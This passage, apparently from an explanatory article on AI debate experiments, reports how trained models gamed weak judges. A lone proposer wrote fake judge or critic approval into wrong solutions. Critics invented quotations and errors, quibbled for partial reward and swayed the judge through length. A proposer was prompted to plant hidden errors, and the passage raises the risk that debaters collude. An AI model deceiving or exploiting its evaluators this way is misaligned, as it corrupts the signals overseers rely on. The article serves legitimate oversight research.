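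The judge's verdicts, by contrast, became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps in the long version with Llama as judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

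A proposer can improve under a judge this bad because the slope of its reward, a + b − 1, can still be positive. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, while another, under pressure from a critic, accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, the first judge's verdicts are correct 77% of the time and the second's only 35%. Yet with either judge, a right answer is 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point by comparing the judge to an ordinary reward model, which can be wrong quite often and still improve the model it trains.

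The experiment is weak evidence that debate works. The accuracy curves come from one random seed, the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's prompts, and they did no run with an untrained critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had nearly mastered the questions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its hidden reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which artificially weakened the model.

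### Google DeepMind's version

In their own experiment, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder questions, similar to those in a selective American school contest. The debater was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. When the judge model answered the questions itself, it got about 66% right. The debater started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run.

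Both players reason in private and then write a visible text. The judge rules only on whether the proposer's final answer is right, not on the quality of the reasoning. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Half of each training batch updates the model as proposer and half as critic. The researchers also trained a separate model on the answer key to estimate how much improvement was possible.

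| What supplied the reward | Peak answer accuracy on new questions | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near the peak |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic therefore added 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues call this a small effect and care more about what happened as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when the lone model had peaked, so the model would probably go on training and get worse. That developer would be lucky to match the table's score for the lone model.

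The size of the gain is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs of the lone model and four debate runs with different prompts and limits on the critic. They had only one run with the answer key. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one question as independent.

Slower training may also explain the stability. To keep the two players in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A single model trained this slowly would presumably also take longer to find its judge's weaknesses. However, the proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through the run and its accuracy held up after that, which is some evidence against this explanation.

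### How the lone model fooled its judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments into its solution in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic who could find nothing wrong. About 30% of the way through training, 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. It also took shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

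One question was about a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, during the day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 is done. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

In the model's solution, any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, and letter 9 always comes next. Counting one order for each pile gave the answer 128. But if letters 2 and 5 are left, letter 9 might arrive before the secretary types either of them, between the two, or after both, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. That makes four orders for this pile alone, and the correct total is 704. The solution also included the claims that the critic "can't find flaws", although there was no critic, and that the problem was an "easy win".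 The judge went through the same steps and accepted the answer.

When the model trained with a real critic, its solutions late in training did not use these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. One possible reason is that an invented critic who approves of everything is less persuasive when a real one speaks next. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or why.

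Some critiques worked as they are supposed to in theory. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. It had found a limit that any solution must respect, then assumed that some three numbers reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that none do, because the equation that should supply the three numbers has only one real solution at that point. The judge correctly rejected the answer, since the true minimum is about 15.97.

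### A proposer told to answer wrongly

Two further tests bear on whether it matters who chooses the answer. In one, the researchers prompted the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately, planting one subtle error that changed the final answer, and hiding it in otherwise careful work. Training then proceeded as before, with the judge's votes as the reward.

At first the proposer obeyed the instruction to give wrong answers, often clumsily. Its conclusions didn't follow from its working, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But its accuracy rose during training to about the same peak as that of a proposer with the normal prompt, and by then its solutions looked no different.

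The judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so the proposer received more reward by ignoring its instructions and solving the problem. It could do this because it chose its own answer, which a debater with an assigned position cannot do.

The lone model also went back to right answers, so the test shows the effect of a fairly good judge more than that of an opponent. As in the main experiment, the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. The researchers describe an instruction in a prompt as a mild test. A model that learned to mislead in earlier training may be much harder to correct, as Brown and colleagues found with their critic of health claims.

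### A critic told to be fair

The other test compared two prompts for the critic. The standard prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure. The second prompt matched the critic's reward more closely. It instructed the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and not to endorse a solution even if it could find no mistake.

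With both prompts, the critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, for instance over whether it meant real or complex numbers.

The reward explains this, because the critic can gain without winning a majority. If the solution is right and the critic confirms it, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic earns nothing. If the critic quibbles instead and wins two votes, it earns 0.25. Kenton and colleagues found that quibbles did sometimes win a few votes, but rarely more than half.

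In both tests, the reward affected the models' behavior more than the prompt did. The proposer stopped lying because right answers earned it more reward, and the critic stopped agreeing because agreement never earned it more.

The researchers also weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so despite training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with a normal critic.

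### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, the critic could write as much as it liked. According to the team's summary, its critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then used a penalty to enforce limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the game balanced. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

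The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, so the proposer has to anticipate its objections. Kenton and colleagues have mixed views about this. They want a strict test, since only an overwhelmingly convincing solution should pass. But a critic that has to be brief may be unable to explain a subtle error, and then the judge will miss it.

They now think that a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict the players. That is a considerable concession, because the critic was meant to stop a model from exploiting the judge. In an October 2026 review of this work, Carro and colleagues still list judge exploitation as an open challenge.

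### Is the critic now the one with an assigned side?

Kenton and colleagues describe their critique as a turn "without assigned sides", but the critic's reward in effect assigns it one. Arcadia Alignment's prompts go further. They forbid the critic to concede, and forbid the proposer to concede when it replies. The 2018 principle that no one is forced to lie now applies only to the proposer's opening answer.

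Kenton and colleagues defend this arrangement. After training they keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest, so they mostly don't mind how the critic behaves if the proposer ends up correct. They would regard the protocol as working properly even if the critic lied. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, though a prosecutor would be a closer comparison because the critic's job is to attack.

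The difficulty is that the proposer and critic are the same model. When the judge was weakened, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution and falsely said that the proposer had misread the question. It was rewarded for this, and the rewards updated the same weights that write the answers.

Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because of emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for small misconduct becomes more likely to misbehave in general. Their example is a coding agent that learns to tamper with its tests. Similarly, a model rewarded for inventing quotations might learn to make things up elsewhere. The proposer's solutions showed no sign of this, but the researchers looked only at mathematics and left the link to deception for future work. They mention training separate weights for the two roles, since the roles may interfere with each other's learning,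 though this would double the memory needed. Separate weights might also keep the critic's habits out of the model that people use.

Rewarding the critic for being right would remove the conflict, but it requires known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues had such answers and tried this on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but a critic that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model could often classify solutions correctly but still had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from or because the judge stuck to its initial verdict.

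Allowing draws hasn't worked either. The team's preliminary runs with draws did no better than the lone model, and some may have done worse.

### When the judge is weaker

To test the method with a bigger gap between judge and debaters, Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The lone model exploited this judge very quickly. Debate with one critique slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. That extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge, but here it raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level that one critique had achieved with the normal judge.

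The proposer's replies in these debates used capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge went back to examining the mathematics, which is mild evidence that hearing an answer to the critique helped the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the judge would do better by comparing two solutions from the same model. This setup is close to the 2018 game without the arguments. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it submitted one solution at a time. The judge picked winners for reasons other than correctness, perhaps partly because it had to pick one even when both solutions were right or both were wrong.

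### Does the critic have to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment studied the question without training any models. For each problem, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution was right for each pair of solution and critique. To simulate a proposer or critic that had become better at winning, the researchers gave more weight to the samples that won.

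The weights come from best-of-n selection by the judge's score. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among 50, the chance of keeping it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With n = 10, the top solution gets 18% of the weight and the top ten together get 89%. The same rule in reverse favours the critiques that lower a solution's score most. A solution's score is its average after these critiques, and answer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions. The researchers can strengthen either player separately by raising its n, which would be hard to do in real training.

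One experiment used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Claude usually got them wrong. Without a critic, favouring solutions the judge liked raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic corrected much of this. On programming and proofs, the judge approved fewer solutions, and more of the selected ones were right. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

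Strengthening the critic, however, made almost no difference. A follow-up comment on the post compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. This suggests that critiques help mostly because averaging over them reduces the judge's errors, which doesn't require the critic to try to win.

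One programming problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The solution used a formula that gives 6 for the simplest network with two branches, which has a centre and one neighbour on either side. The right answer is 5. The first step from the centre reaches one neighbour, and each return to the centre then gives an even chance of reaching the other, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. A weak critique gave the answer as 6, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique gave 4 and rejected the formula because it didn't match, and the judge's confidence fell to 0%. The judge was right to reject the solution, but neither critique had the right number. The judge in these tests answered with a single word and did not work through the problem itself.

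The finding is weaker than it looks because the result depends on fewer critiques as the critic's n rises, so the estimates get noisier and could hide a modest gain. Claude also had no hidden reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one. Results also varied by problem: a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where it could find an input that made the program fail, and hurt on one where no critic could find such an input.

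Preliminary runs led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than having no critic, so the researchers consider it essential to train both. Both findings could be correct. Arcadia's method can't reproduce tricks that carry over between problems, so its proposer never learns one that defeats the same critic every time. A trained proposer can learn such a trick, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia's researchers plan to compare their method with full training runs.

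### From mathematics to questions nobody can check

The answer key used to measure these improvements tests accuracy, not honesty. Only the final answer counts toward the score, so a proposer that gets it right and then fakes the judge's approval loses no points. Much of the rise from below 66% to 75% probably came from the model getting better at mathematics, as it also did when it trained on the answer key. The proposer that stopped lying is better evidence about honesty, because it had been told to solve the problem and then say something else.

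The judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems itself, which left it unusually well placed to resist persuasion. It would have no comparable ability on questions of values or questions with ambiguous answers, where Kenton and colleagues expect flattering and plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones. If the judge accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, the reward would no longer favour the truth, even if the model knew it well. Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics helped only when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and they also warn against assuming that their results carry over to fuzzier questions.

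Mathematics may be harder to judge than other subjects in one respect. A flawed solution can still end in the right number, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection may have to work out the answer from scratch. In a research plan or a legal analysis, a flaw in the reasoning would count directly against the answer.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the questions, and the result is less encouraging. The model that learned from the answer key did much better on its training questions than on new ones, while the gap was small for the models that learned from a judge. The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. If a model trains on many tasks, a few on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore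 affect its answers on all the others.

It isn't settled whether training on people's approval makes models better at misleading them. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 paper reporting that models trained on human feedback became more convincing while still being wrong. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later critique, describes bugs in that paper's experiments. Its writers consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions, but they have only partial evidence that fixing them removes the effect.

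To test debate on fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a small model with a small judge, then scoring the results with a more powerful judge not used in training. This would catch tricks that fool only the small judge but miss errors that both judges make. Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that such errors are common enough to matter, because judges from different developers had the same doubts.

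Even a reliable verdict leaves some of a debater's conduct unsupervised. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters can still choose which true things to mention and how to frame them, and can pursue other aims that way. Debate also gives an accurate signal only if the critic and proposer both try as hard as they can to win, and Kenton and colleagues accept that two models with bad intentions could easily collude to fool the judge. Their plan relies on starting with a model that isn't yet inclined to collude and training it so that colluding never becomes the better move.
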